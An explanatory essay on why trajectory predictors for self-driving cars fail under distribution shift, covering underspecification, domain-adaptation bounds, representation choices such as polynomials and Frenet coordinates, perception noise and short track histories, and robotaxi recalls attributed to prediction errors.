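Suppose every car in a log drives at 10 metres per second. The rule "keep the present speed" predicts that a car will be 30 metres further along after three seconds, and so does the rule "drive at 10 metres per second". Both have zero error on the log and on any part of it that the developer withholds, and adding another million cars at 10 metres per second would not help the developer choose between them. On a road where cars drive at 15 metres per second, however, the first rule predicts 45 metres and the second predicts 30.

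These are two of infinitely many rules that fit. If the predicted distance is $a + bv$, every pair of parameters with $a + 10b = 30$ fits the log perfectly. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, changes the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both parameters start at zero, it ends at the fitting pair closest to zero. With speeds in metres per second, that pair is $a = 0.30$ and $b = 2.97$, which predicts 44.9 metres for a car at 15 metres per second. Developers often rescale their inputs. If this one divides all speeds by 100 before training, the same procedure on the same log returns a rule that predicts 30.1 metres for the same car. Rescaling, which most people would consider routine, therefore changes what the predictor does on faster roads, while the test score stays perfect.

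The variation in speed in real logs helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the logged speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the distances scatter by 1 metre around the true line. With 1,000 cars, the standard error of the slope $b$ is $1/(0.1\sqrt{1000})$, or about 0.32. At 15 metres per second, which is 5 above the logged average, the prediction is uncertain by about 1.6 metres. If the speeds had varied ten times as much, the uncertainty would be about 0.16 metres. Reaching that precision with the original range of speeds would take 100,000 cars.

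D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similarly low error on withheld data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the predictor that does best on the training distribution has to rely on a misleading cue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Retraining on those images would reproduce the fault, because the ink helps any network predict the diagnosis in them. In an underspecified problem, the hypothesis space may contain a good predictor, and training may return it on one run and a worse one on another.

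This can happen even in a small hypothesis space. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with only two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infectiousness $D$. Early in an epidemic, case numbers determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, so many pairs of values fit equally well. Two such pairs fit the early data identically but gave predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

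The Intelligent Driver Model has the same weakness in dense traffic. If every car in a log follows a leader at a steady 10 metres per second and the model's minimum gap is 2 metres, a driver with a desired speed of 20 metres per second and a time gap of 1.5 seconds keeps a distance of 17.6 metres. So does a driver with a desired speed of 30 metres per second and a time gap of 1.545 seconds. The two drivers look the same in the log, but when the leader turns off, the first will accelerate to 20 metres per second and the second to 30.

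D'Amour and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records, varying only which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants each predictor used. All performed about equally well on British patients withheld from training. Their performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and a predictor's rank on the British patients was a poor guide to its rank on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

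For neural networks, they recommend training the same design several times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and then comparing the copies on tests outside the training distribution. If the copies agree on withheld data but disagree on those tests, the logs have not determined how the model behaves outside that distribution. The study has no driving example, but a developer could easily run this comparison on a trajectory predictor, using data from a second city as the test.

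### A bound for a changed distribution

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that allows the distribution to change. Hoeffding's inequality does not, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out. The new bound covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a car will pass a crosswalk within three seconds. In the form given by *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), it holds for every function $h$ in $H$:

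$$R_{\text{deploy}}(h) \le R_{\text{log}}(h) + d_H + \lambda_H$$

$$d_H = \sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\big|P_{\text{log}}(h_1\neq h_2) - P_{\text{deploy}}(h_1\neq h_2)\big|, \qquad \lambda_H = \min_{h\in H}\big[R_{\text{log}}(h)+R_{\text{deploy}}(h)\big]$$

The term $R_{\text{log}}(h)$ is the error rate under the logged distribution, which a withheld test set can estimate. The divergence $d_H$ compares how often two functions disagree in the logs with how often they disagree in deployment, and takes the pair for which this changes most. The joint error $\lambda_H$ is the combined error, in both places, of the single function that does best overall. (Some texts, including *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), put a factor of one half before the divergence, which goes with a definition twice as large.)

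To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that does best overall. Whenever $h$ is wrong in deployment, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $R_{\text{deploy}}(h)$ is at most $R_{\text{deploy}}(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. By the definition of $d_H$, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the logs by at most $d_H$. In the logs, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens in a fraction of at most $R_{\text{log}}(h) + R_{\text{log}}(h^*)$ of scenes. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

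The two speed rules show how the terms interact when the task is to predict whether a car will pass a crosswalk 40 metres ahead within three seconds. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, both rules predict that it will not. For a car travelling at 15, "keep the present speed" predicts that it will, and "drive at 10 metres per second" predicts that it will not. If 40% of the cars on the new road drive at 15 metres per second, the rules never disagree in the log but disagree in 40% of scenes on the new road, so $d_H$ is 0.4. If cars do keep their speed, $\lambda_H$ is zero, and the bound allows either rule an error rate of up to 40%. "Drive at 10 metres per second" is wrong in 40% of scenes, while "keep the present speed" makes no errors. The bound is the same for both because it does not use information about which rule is right.

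A developer could remove "drive at 10 metres per second" from the hypothesis space. Only one function then remains, so no two can disagree and $d_H$ falls to zero. If cars keep their speed, the remaining rule is correct and the developer has gained a guarantee. But if the faster cars slow down to 10 metres per second before the crosswalk, the remaining rule is wrong in 40% of scenes and $\lambda_H$ rises to 0.4. In that case, shrinking the hypothesis space has moved the risk from $d_H$ to $\lambda_H$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a small divergence is not enough if no function in the set does well in both domains.

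The divergence depends on the hypothesis space because a change in the scenes matters only if some function in $H$ responds to it. If no function in $H$ uses the colour of a car, a city full of yellow taxis adds nothing to $d_H$. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) relates this term to how well the functions in $H$ can distinguish the two places. A transformer over raw points can detect very fine differences, so its divergence may be close to 1, and the bound would then be uninformative.

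A developer can estimate the divergence from scenes in the new place without recording what happens next, although *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that finding the worst pair of functions is hard in practice. The joint error depends on what road users there do next, so it can't be estimated from scenes alone. Restricting the hypothesis space therefore replaces a risk that a developer could in principle measure from scenes with one that can be assessed only with new recordings or good prior knowledge of traffic.

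### Polynomials and raw points on two datasets

Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, tested whether a smaller hypothesis space helps with real traffic. They trained three designs on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data without further training. QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) work with raw points. The researchers' own design, "Everything Polynomial" (EP, about 345,000 parameters), represents past motion, lanes and predicted paths as polynomials.

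The tasks in the two datasets differ, so the team harmonised them. They gave every predictor five seconds of history, as in Argoverse 2, which leaves 4.1 seconds of future to score in a Waymo scenario. They kept only lane centre lines and crosswalks from the maps, because Waymo has no lane boundaries inside junctions. Each scenario has one target, never the ego vehicle, that is visible throughout. This produced 199,908 training scenarios from Argoverse 2 and 42,465 test scenarios from Waymo. Removing map details had little effect on QCNet's accuracy on Argoverse 2, so the harmonised task does not seem to disadvantage it unfairly there.

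EP has several versions. EP-Q is trained to predict all road users in a scene equally, as QCNet is. EP-F is trained mainly to predict the target, with the other road users as a side task, as in Forecast-MAE. Every error in the table is the minADE of a single predicted path, in metres. The last two columns show the reverse experiment, with the updated figures from Yao's thesis.

| Predictor | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
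|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.823 | 1.659 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.889 | 1.614 |
| EP-F | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.826 | 1.524 |
| EP-Q | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.821 | 1.464 |

Among predictors trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q was the least accurate on that dataset but the most accurate on Waymo. Its error fell by 0.022 metres on the unfamiliar data, while QCNet's rose by 0.413 and Forecast-MAE's by 0.755. With six paths, however, QCNet remained slightly better on Waymo, with a minADE of 0.516 metres against EP-Q's 0.530 and a minFDE of 1.016 against 1.150. The predictor whose error rises least on new data therefore may not have the lowest error there, which is what a vehicle needs.

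EP was still more robust after the researchers shrank Forecast-MAE to 313,000 parameters and QCNet to 413,000, so parameter counts don't explain the result. A more likely reason is that EP's polynomials largely remove differences in how datasets space the points along a lane. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as a start point and an end point, whereas Waymo stores many points along it. A network that reads raw points can come to depend on this spacing, which has nothing to do with traffic. EP's preprocessing converts both lanes to cubic curves, so functions that depend on the spacing are largely outside its hypothesis space.

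The polynomials account for only part of the gain. Training on every road user also contributed a good deal, since a version of EP trained only on the targets had an error 0.26 metres higher on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. The filter that turns past motion into polynomials also uses noise and motion statistics that Yao estimated separately for each dataset, so EP had some information about the Waymo data before it was tested there. A company could calibrate its own sensors in a similar way.

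The disadvantage of EP-Q's small design is clearest in the official Argoverse 2 test, with six predicted paths over six seconds. EP-Q's minADE there was 0.841 metres, 31% higher than QCNet's 0.643. Polynomials can follow real paths to within centimetres, so the polynomial output cannot account for a gap of 20 centimetres. The small network is a more plausible cause, and the researchers say they did not prioritise scaling it up.

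Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) then reversed the experiment in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, training on 472,235 Waymo scenarios and testing on Argoverse 2. They expected every design to transfer better with more than twice as much training data, but EP-Q's added minADE rose from −0.022 to +0.643 metres. EP-Q was still the most accurate design on the unfamiliar data, but all of them did badly.

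They offer two explanations. The first is that harmonising the data made the Waymo task easier. Waymo chose its targets for interesting motion after the first 1.1 seconds. With five seconds of history, part of a turn may already be over when the prediction begins, and the researchers confirmed that motion after the five-second mark stays closer to constant velocity. A predictor trained on these easier cases may be unprepared for Argoverse 2. The second explanation is noise. For vehicles 20 metres away, Yao estimates that the distance error in the tracks is 6.2 centimetres in Argoverse 2 and 2.7 centimetres in Waymo. Polynomials smooth out noise, which may help a predictor trained on noisy tracks and tested on clean ones, but do little for one trained on clean tracks and tested on noisy ones.

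QCNet was also handicapped by a limit on its input. It ran out of memory on the Waymo maps, so the team gave it only the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest to the ego vehicle. In Yao's 2026 thesis, raising the limit to 150 map elements, the same as EP's, made little difference. QCNet's added minADE with six paths fell only from 0.351 to 0.330 metres, still well above EP-Q's 0.252. Yao also gives a third possible cause of the asymmetry, that all the designs used training settings tuned for Argoverse 2, but leaves the question open.

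Some of the asymmetry comes from how the added error is measured. It is the difference between scores on two test sets, so it looks small whenever the unfamiliar set is the easier one. Comparing two copies of EP-Q on the same test set, one trained on Waymo and the other on Argoverse 2, avoids this. The copy trained on the other dataset has an error 0.318 metres higher on Waymo and 0.303 metres higher on Argoverse 2 than the copy trained on the matching dataset. By this measure, the added error is about the same in both directions, and the large swing mostly reflects a difference in difficulty between the test sets. The comparison is imperfect because the two copies were trained on different amounts of data and different lengths of future.

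The same calculation gives mixed results for small hypothesis spaces. With one path, QCNet lost 0.492 metres on Waymo and 0.757 on Argoverse 2, much more than EP-Q. With six paths, the two lost almost the same on Waymo (0.168 metres for QCNet and 0.171 for EP-Q), but QCNet lost more than twice as much as EP-Q on Argoverse 2. The published tables give only one result per design, without the repeated training runs that D'Amour and colleagues recommend, so small differences between designs could be due to the random seed.

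### Road-aligned coordinates

Using Frenet coordinates also restricts a predictor, by limiting how its output can depend on the shape of the road. These coordinates describe a position by the distance $s$ along a reference line, usually the lane centre, and the sideways offset $d$ from it. A car that follows this line around a bend at a steady 10 metres per second traces an arc on an ordinary map, but in Frenet coordinates it has $s = 10t$ and $d = 0$, like a car on a straight road. A network trained only on straight roads can thus produce a sensible path around a bend.

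In 2023, Ye, Zhou and Wang proposed these road-aligned coordinates to make predictors less sensitive to unfamiliar roads. They divided the Argoverse data into domains with clearly different distributions, trained on some and tested on others. Leading networks became much less accurate in the unseen domains, and road-aligned coordinates noticeably improved their performance. This split isolates differences between scenes well, but it is an easier test than moving from Argoverse 2 to Waymo because the sensors, tracking software and map format stay the same.

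The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the reference line. At a junction, a car may be about to follow any of several lanes, and each gives different coordinates. A pedestrian who crosses the road or a driver who cuts across a car park follows no lane. Map errors also cause coordinate errors.

The conversion to Frenet coordinates can also remove useful information. Drivers slow down for tight bends, but a bend looks straight in these coordinates. A car taking a bend of 20-metre radius at 15 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of $15^2/20$, or about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The network therefore needs the curvature as a separate input, and it can learn how curvature affects speed only from logs that contain bends.

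### Physics-guided models

The laws of motion are the same in every city, so they are an attractive basis for restricting a predictor's hypothesis space. Some researchers have combined transformers with the Intelligent Driver Model for this reason, but according to *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, such hybrids were tested only within a single dataset. That paper's model uses the bicycle model instead and was tested across datasets.

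The network contains six small components that each estimate how quickly a vehicle's heading and speed are changing. A numerical solver starts from the vehicle's current state and adds up these changes to produce six rough paths. Further layers compare the paths with the map and the other road users, and a final layer outputs the predicted positions.

Since that final layer can output any positions, the predicted paths don't have to obey the bicycle model. The physics is an inductive bias that gives the network a good starting point without limiting the hypothesis space. The rough paths don't strictly follow the bicycle model either, because the network estimates the rate of turning directly instead of calculating it from a steering angle, so it can rotate a stationary car.

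The developers first trained the model on 35,058 Pittsburgh scenes from the nuPlan dataset and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. With six paths, its minADE was 0.897 metres, against 1.036 for the next-best model, a transformer called Wayformer. They then trained on a tenth of the Waymo training scenes and tested on nuPlan. In that test, its lead shrank from 0.139 metres to 0.025, and the miss rates were almost identical at 31.5% and 31.7%.

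The paper suggests that, given enough data, ordinary networks also learn things that carry over to new places. But a tenth of the Waymo training set is about 49,000 scenes, only 40% more than the Pittsburgh set, and it covers six cities instead of one, so variety may have mattered more than quantity. The test data also changed, so we can't be sure, but the result fits the toy example, in which a wider range of speeds helped far more than extra cars.

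The physics also makes the model slower. It needs 37 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 14 for Wayformer, though this is within the 100 milliseconds that the developers take as the real-time limit. They acknowledge that the bicycle model simplifies real vehicles. It also poorly describes pedestrians, who can stop, turn on the spot and step sideways.

### Causal and invariant features

Physics restricts the path, but a predictor can also go wrong by relying on scene features that predict motion in one city and not in another. Researchers who work on causal or invariant features try to exclude these and keep only features that predict motion everywhere. Some specify in advance which features cause which behaviour, or have people label the road users that influence a driver. Those labels also make it possible to test predictors by removing irrelevant road users from the scene.

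The physics-guided model attempts this without labels. Its network turns the map into a list of numbers, and the developers designate the first half of the list as invariant and the second half as specific to the city. During training, the network makes one prediction with the full list and another with the second half replaced by random noise. A penalty on the difference between the two predictions trains the network to encode the information it uses for prediction in the first half.

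On nuScenes, removing this mechanism raised the minADE from 0.853 to 1.031 metres, and removing the physics raised it to 1.010. Removing both raised it to 1.484, worse than several ordinary networks. Both components help this particular design.

The evidence that the mechanism finds invariant features is weaker. The mechanism's effect depends heavily on how much of the list counts as invariant. With 40% or 60% instead of half, the error was 0.999 or 0.972 metres respectively, which would remove most of the lead over Wayformer. The developers compared these settings on nuScenes itself, so they chose the design partly from results in the supposedly unseen cities. The full model's error in these tests differs from the 0.897 metres in the main comparison, which is an average over three training runs. This suggests that the random seed has a noticeable effect.

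A more basic difficulty is also that all the training scenes in this experiment came from Pittsburgh, and logs from one city cannot show which features differ between cities. The noise leaves the network with less information about the map, which may well make it less likely to memorise local detail. But if every lane in the logs has the same width, a rule that depends on lane width fits as well as one that ignores it, and either could end up in the "invariant" half.

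D'Amour and colleagues note that this is why methods for finding causal relationships often use data from several environments. If a feature predicts braking in Pittsburgh and Phoenix but not in Singapore, a learner with logs from all three cities can discard it. Logs from the two American cities alone would contain no evidence against the feature.

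## What changes between the logs and the road

Adding logs from Singapore to logs from Pittsburgh and Phoenix would expose some misleading features, but it would also mix two traffic conventions, because people in Singapore drive on the left. Whether a predictor can handle the mixture depends on its input. If the map lists which lane segments lead into which, it shows the direction of travel, so driving on the left is mainly covariate shift. The lanes are arranged differently, but people still follow them. If the map shows only where the road surface is, driving on the left is concept shift, because a car leaving a side street joins the left half of the road in one country and the right half in another, and nothing in the input indicates which half it will join.

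*Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) shows examples of a network predicting paths on the wrong side of the road. The network learned from recordings of both left-hand and right-hand traffic, and the researchers strongly believe that this mixture is the cause. The examples alone can't prove it, but the explanation makes sense. If 30% of otherwise identical training scenes came from places that drive on the left, a well-trained network would give the left side a probability of about 30% everywhere.

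Most US states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, while most European countries don't. Moving a predictor between them causes concept shift if its input includes the colour of the light but not the local rule. Wang and colleagues also list driving norms and regulations among the changes that self-driving cars may encounter. Norms, such as how readily drivers let others merge, are harder to add to the input than rules because nobody publishes maps of how they vary by district.

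A new road layout is covariate shift if drivers would handle it the same way where the logs were recorded and where the predictor is deployed. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) trained three predictors in one city and tested them in a second with more unusual road geometry. All three were less accurate there, but accuracy fell least for the one that built its predictions around possible goals on the map. The other two tended to extend a car's current motion where the road curved. Some of the drop may have occurred because the second city's roads are harder to predict on, which would also have raised the error of a predictor trained there.

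*UniTraj* (2024) compared cities within a single dataset, so differences in data format could not explain the result. The prediction network AutoBot was still less accurate in cities where it had not trained. The researchers found the Singapore result unsurprising because traffic there drives on the left, but the city's roads and drivers also differ in other ways. Road shape can matter a great deal even within a familiar city. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues edited the road shape in benchmark scenes and made predicted paths leave the road in more than 60% of them.

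The measured drop in performance also depends on the metric. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) transferred a network called VectorNet between recordings of Chinese merging lanes and German roundabouts. On average, minADE rose by only 0.08 metres and minFDE by 0.38 metres, but the miss rate rose by up to about 70%. These results are compatible because, with a threshold of 2 metres, an increase in error from 1.8 to 2.2 metres turns a hit into a miss. Many of the recorded futures also lasted less than three seconds, which left little time for errors to grow.

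Those recordings differed in who was on the road as well as in layout. The researchers partly blamed the mix of road users for VectorNet's 46% miss rate at one roundabout, even though it had trained on matching data. A change in the proportions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians is covariate shift. A new kind of vehicle can cause concept shift if the perception software has no category for it. For example, if the software labels people on electric scooters as pedestrians, some "pedestrians" will travel at 6 metres per second and be unable to stop within a step.

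### Live tracks instead of corrected ones

Perception errors can cause a shift even on the streets where the company recorded its logs. Suppose that the true sideways speed $s$ of cars in a lane varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and that a live tracker adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow normal distributions, the average true speed behind a measured speed $m$ is

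$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

In perfectly corrected logs, $\sigma_e$ is zero and the measured speed is the true speed. A car that moves sideways at a steady 0.6 metres per second in these logs will be 1.8 metres to the side after three seconds. On the road, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_e$ might both be 0.3 metres per second. Cars measured at 0.6 metres per second would then have an average true speed of 0.3, so the best forecast would be 0.9 metres. A predictor trained on the corrected logs would still forecast 1.8 metres, and the planner might brake for a lane change that isn't happening.

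This is concept shift, because the same measured input now has a different average future. The mix of inputs changes too, since noise makes large measured speeds more common. A company that keeps its sensor recordings can reduce the problem by running its live tracker on them, then training the predictor with those tracks as inputs and the corrected tracks as the futures to predict.

Live tracks also contain gaps and mistaken identities. When two pedestrians pass close together, a tracker may swap them, so that one person's history continues with the other's position. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) criticises existing predictors for treating matches between detections and tracks as certain. Its own network also receives a measure of how well each new detection fits the existing track, which controls how the detection updates the network's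 record of past motion.

*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) repeated its experiments with a popular tracker's output in place of the dataset's tracks. The two predictors that used tracks became only slightly less accurate on average, but identity switches made predictions clearly worse in some crowded scenes. An average over all road users can hide such cases, even though a vehicle has the least room for error in crowds.

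Gaps in tracks can have a larger effect. In *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021), researchers randomly removed an average of up to 60% of the positions from the histories. The miss rates of two comparison predictors rose by about 30–40%, while the miss rate of the researchers' own predictor rose by only 3.6%. They had retrained all three on tracks with gaps and marked the missing positions in the input, so a predictor trained only on complete tracks would probably do worse.

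### Four pedestrian predictors in Tartu

In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad tested four published predictors on the output of live perception software. They replayed raw lidar data through an open-source driving system, using 18 recordings from an automated car in Tartu, Estonia, that total four and a quarter hours. A detector found the pedestrians, a simple tracker linked the detections, and each predictor had 0.4 seconds to forecast the next 4.8 seconds of movement from the previous 3.2. The team used predictors already trained on older pedestrian datasets because tracking errors made the Tartu data unsuitable for training.

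The table gives average errors in metres. For Tartu, the researchers calculated a new error whenever a pedestrian's track gained a point, averaged the errors for each pedestrian, and counted only the best predicted path. The last column gives published results on ETH/UCY, a standard pedestrian benchmark, where the learned predictors predicted 20 paths and the constant-velocity model predicted one.

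| Predictor | Tartu, 1 path | Tartu, 5 paths | Tartu, 10 paths | ETH/UCY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.605 | – | – | 0.52 |
| PECNet | 1.749 | 1.637 | 1.564 | 0.29 |
| SGNet | 1.845 | 1.390 | 1.297 | 0.18 |
| GATraj | 1.871 | 1.133 | 0.918 | 0.17 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.587 | 1.909 | too slow | – |

When each model was limited to one path, no learned predictor beat the constant-velocity model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PECNet and SGNet, which don't assign probabilities to their paths, so the researchers picked one of each model's paths at random. GATraj and MUSE-VAE do assign probabilities, and their most probable paths were still 17% and 61% worse than the constant-velocity model's. With ten paths, GATraj's error was 43% lower than the constant-velocity model's, but a planner would have to deal with all ten.

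The study can't isolate the effect of live perception on these results, because the city and its pedestrians also differed from the training data. Many people in Tartu were standing still, which suits a constant-velocity model. The future paths used as ground truth came from the same live tracker as the histories, so errors in the ground truth may account for some of the measured error. When the team replayed one recording 20 times, timing differences in the software alone gave standard deviations of about 3–6%.

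The constant-velocity model's error was three times as large in Tartu as on ETH/UCY, although the model has no trained parameters that could fit one place better than another. The motion in Tartu must have been harder to extrapolate, the tracks noisier, or the averaging stricter. The learned predictors faced the same difficulty, so their higher errors are not all due to a mismatch with their training data.

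MUSE-VAE's results are better evidence of such a mismatch. It was the only one of the four predictors to use a map. Among the three with published results on nuScenes, it had the lowest five-path error, but it was the least accurate in Tartu. Zabolotnii and colleagues conclude that what it had learned about maps did not transfer to a city with a different layout.

### Short histories

A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may have been visible for only half a second, but an accurate forecast is more urgent for that pedestrian than for most. Zabolotnii and colleagues report that their car often detected pedestrians only when they were already very close. Benchmarks tend to leave out such cases. For example, when Yao and colleagues compared Argoverse 2 and Waymo, they kept only targets that were visible throughout.

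A short history reduces accuracy in two ways. It lacks information that training cannot restore, and it differs from the inputs the network was trained on, which is covariate shift. Xu and Fu separate these effects in *Adapting to Length Shift*. They trained a network on full histories, tested it on shortened ones, and compared it with copies of the same network trained at the shorter length. The copies lack the same information, so any difference in accuracy comes from the length mismatch.

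The transformer AgentFormer had a minADE of 1.86 metres over five paths on nuScenes with the full four time steps. HiVT, also a transformer, had a minADE of 0.69 metres over six paths on the first Argoverse dataset with the full 30 steps.

| Network | Steps available | Trained on full histories | Trained at this length | Added by lost information | Added by mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 3 of 4 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
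| AgentFormer | 2 of 4 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| HiVT | 20 of 30 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| HiVT | 10 of 30 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

With the shortest histories, the mismatch added more error than the lost information did. The split is less consistent for minFDE. When HiVT had only 10 steps of history, its minFDE rose by 0.44 metres, of which 0.39 came from lost information.

Xu and Fu trace the mismatch to two components. A transformer receives a numerical code for each time step, and in AgentFormer this code depends on the length of the history, so removing early steps changes the codes of the remaining steps. The network also rescales its internal values using parameters learned from full histories. Their solution, the FlexiLength Network, learns separate codes and rescaling parameters for short, medium and long histories but shares all other parameters. It is also trained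 to bring its forecasts from shorter histories closer to its forecast from the full one.

With this method, HiVT's error fell from 1.23 to 0.81 metres with 10-step histories and from 0.69 to 0.65 metres with full histories. Simply mixing histories of different lengths in training was less successful. It reduced AgentFormer's error with two-step histories from 2.26 to 2.14 metres but increased it with four-step histories from 1.86 to 1.94 metres.

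Short histories are one of the easier shifts to prepare for, because developers can create as many examples as they like by cutting the beginnings off logged tracks. They can't create a log of tram traffic that way. But each design needs its own test, as the Tartu results show. When the researchers shortened the history from eight points to two, SGNet's error with five paths rose by 58%, GATraj's by 13%, and MUSE-VAE's hardly at all. MUSE-VAE had apparently made little use of the earlier points.

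### Scenes selected for interest

Selecting scenes by what a car did next can greatly inflate the share of turns in a dataset. Suppose that 10% of cars approaching a junction in a certain way turn. If a company keeps every turn and one in five of the other cases, turns make up $0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.2)$, or about 36%, of the dataset. A network trained on it would predict a 36% chance of a turn where the true chance is 10%, and its estimate would look accurate on the held-out scenes because the company selected them in the same way.

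Weights that depend on the outcome as well as the approach can correct this. Giving each case without a turn a weight of five restores the original 10%. Choosing these weights requires knowing how often the company kept each kind of case. A company that mines its own recordings can save these rates, while outside researchers rely on what it publishes.

A dataset built by searching for interesting scenes can still contain too few of the most demanding ones. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* compared the dataset with independently collected trajectories from commercial robotaxi operations in Phoenix. The Waymo dataset underrepresented sharp braking and short gaps between vehicles. Smoothing may explain some of the missing braking. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, averaging its acceleration over one-second windows lowers the peak to 3 m/s².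 But the two sets of trajectories came from different places, periods, operating conditions and sensors, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to any one of these.

Deployment tests also have selection effects. Zabolotnii and colleagues chose 18 recordings from more than 3,400, looking for many pedestrians, long uninterrupted drives and little bad weather. Their results therefore don't cover heavy rain or snow, where live perception would probably be worse.

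### Changes after the recording

Streets change after a predictor's training data are collected. If a city lowers a speed limit from 30 to 20 mph, cars on the same map start to drive more slowly, which is concept shift unless the input includes the new limit. Road works can also make the map wrong. Where cones close a lane, cars cross a line they would normally follow, and a predictor that relies on the stored map will predict that they stay in the closed lane.

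Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in 2026 because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Five such events occurred in Phoenix on 19 April alone, when vehicles drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the problem to failures to recognise the zones and to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so this isn't evidence of a prediction fault. Waymo also recalled vehicles that year because they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

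### Recalls attributed to prediction

Several robotaxi companies have named prediction in the safety defect reports that US manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But a wrong prediction does not by itself show that the distribution has shifted. If cars in some scene turn right 95% of the time, even a perfect predictor will favour the wrong path in one case out of twenty.

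The earliest of these cases, a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi on 3 June 2022, may be an example of this. The robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for right turns and buses, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the robotaxi predicted that the car would turn right into its path, and braked hard. The car went straight and hit the robotaxi's rear right side.

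Most cars in a right-turn lane turn right, so the forecast had some basis. But taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at that speed would require about 21 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to brake sharply before turning, which made a right turn less likely than the lane alone suggested. A network trained mostly on cars that approach at legal speeds might never learn this. Cruise doesn't describe its training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

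Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. If the turns were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4.9 million to one in 22,000, which is too wide for a useful estimate of how often the problem would recur. The company temporarily stopped making these turns, reduced its operating area, and released software with better prediction in similar conditions. Cruise argued in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that the vehicle had chosen the less dangerous of two risks, and noted that it filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion.

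The next recall is weaker evidence of a shift. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the vehicle first detected both sections of the bus, which then pulled out so that the rear section hid the front. The bus was slowing down, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the vehicle braked too late. Cruise dates the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, so the software had changed since the earlier drives, but the report gives no sign that buses or their drivers behaved differently.

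A collision in Phoenix looks more like the result of an unfamiliar scene. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and states that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) attributed the error to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

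A car under its own power moves roughly in the direction it is facing, and this is nearly always true in driving logs. A predictor can learn this pattern from data, or its designers can build it in with a motion model such as the bicycle model. Either way, its forecast for a pickup towed backwards and at an angle is likely to be wrong. Waymo calls the configuration "exceptionally rare" but gives no number, and it doesn't say which kind of predictor it used or whether its logs contained similar tows.

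The second collision also shows how errors can repeat across a fleet. Every vehicle with the same software is likely to misjudge the same scene, whereas two human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake within minutes of each other. Two collisions with one pickup therefore give much less evidence of how often such scenes occur than two independent observations would.

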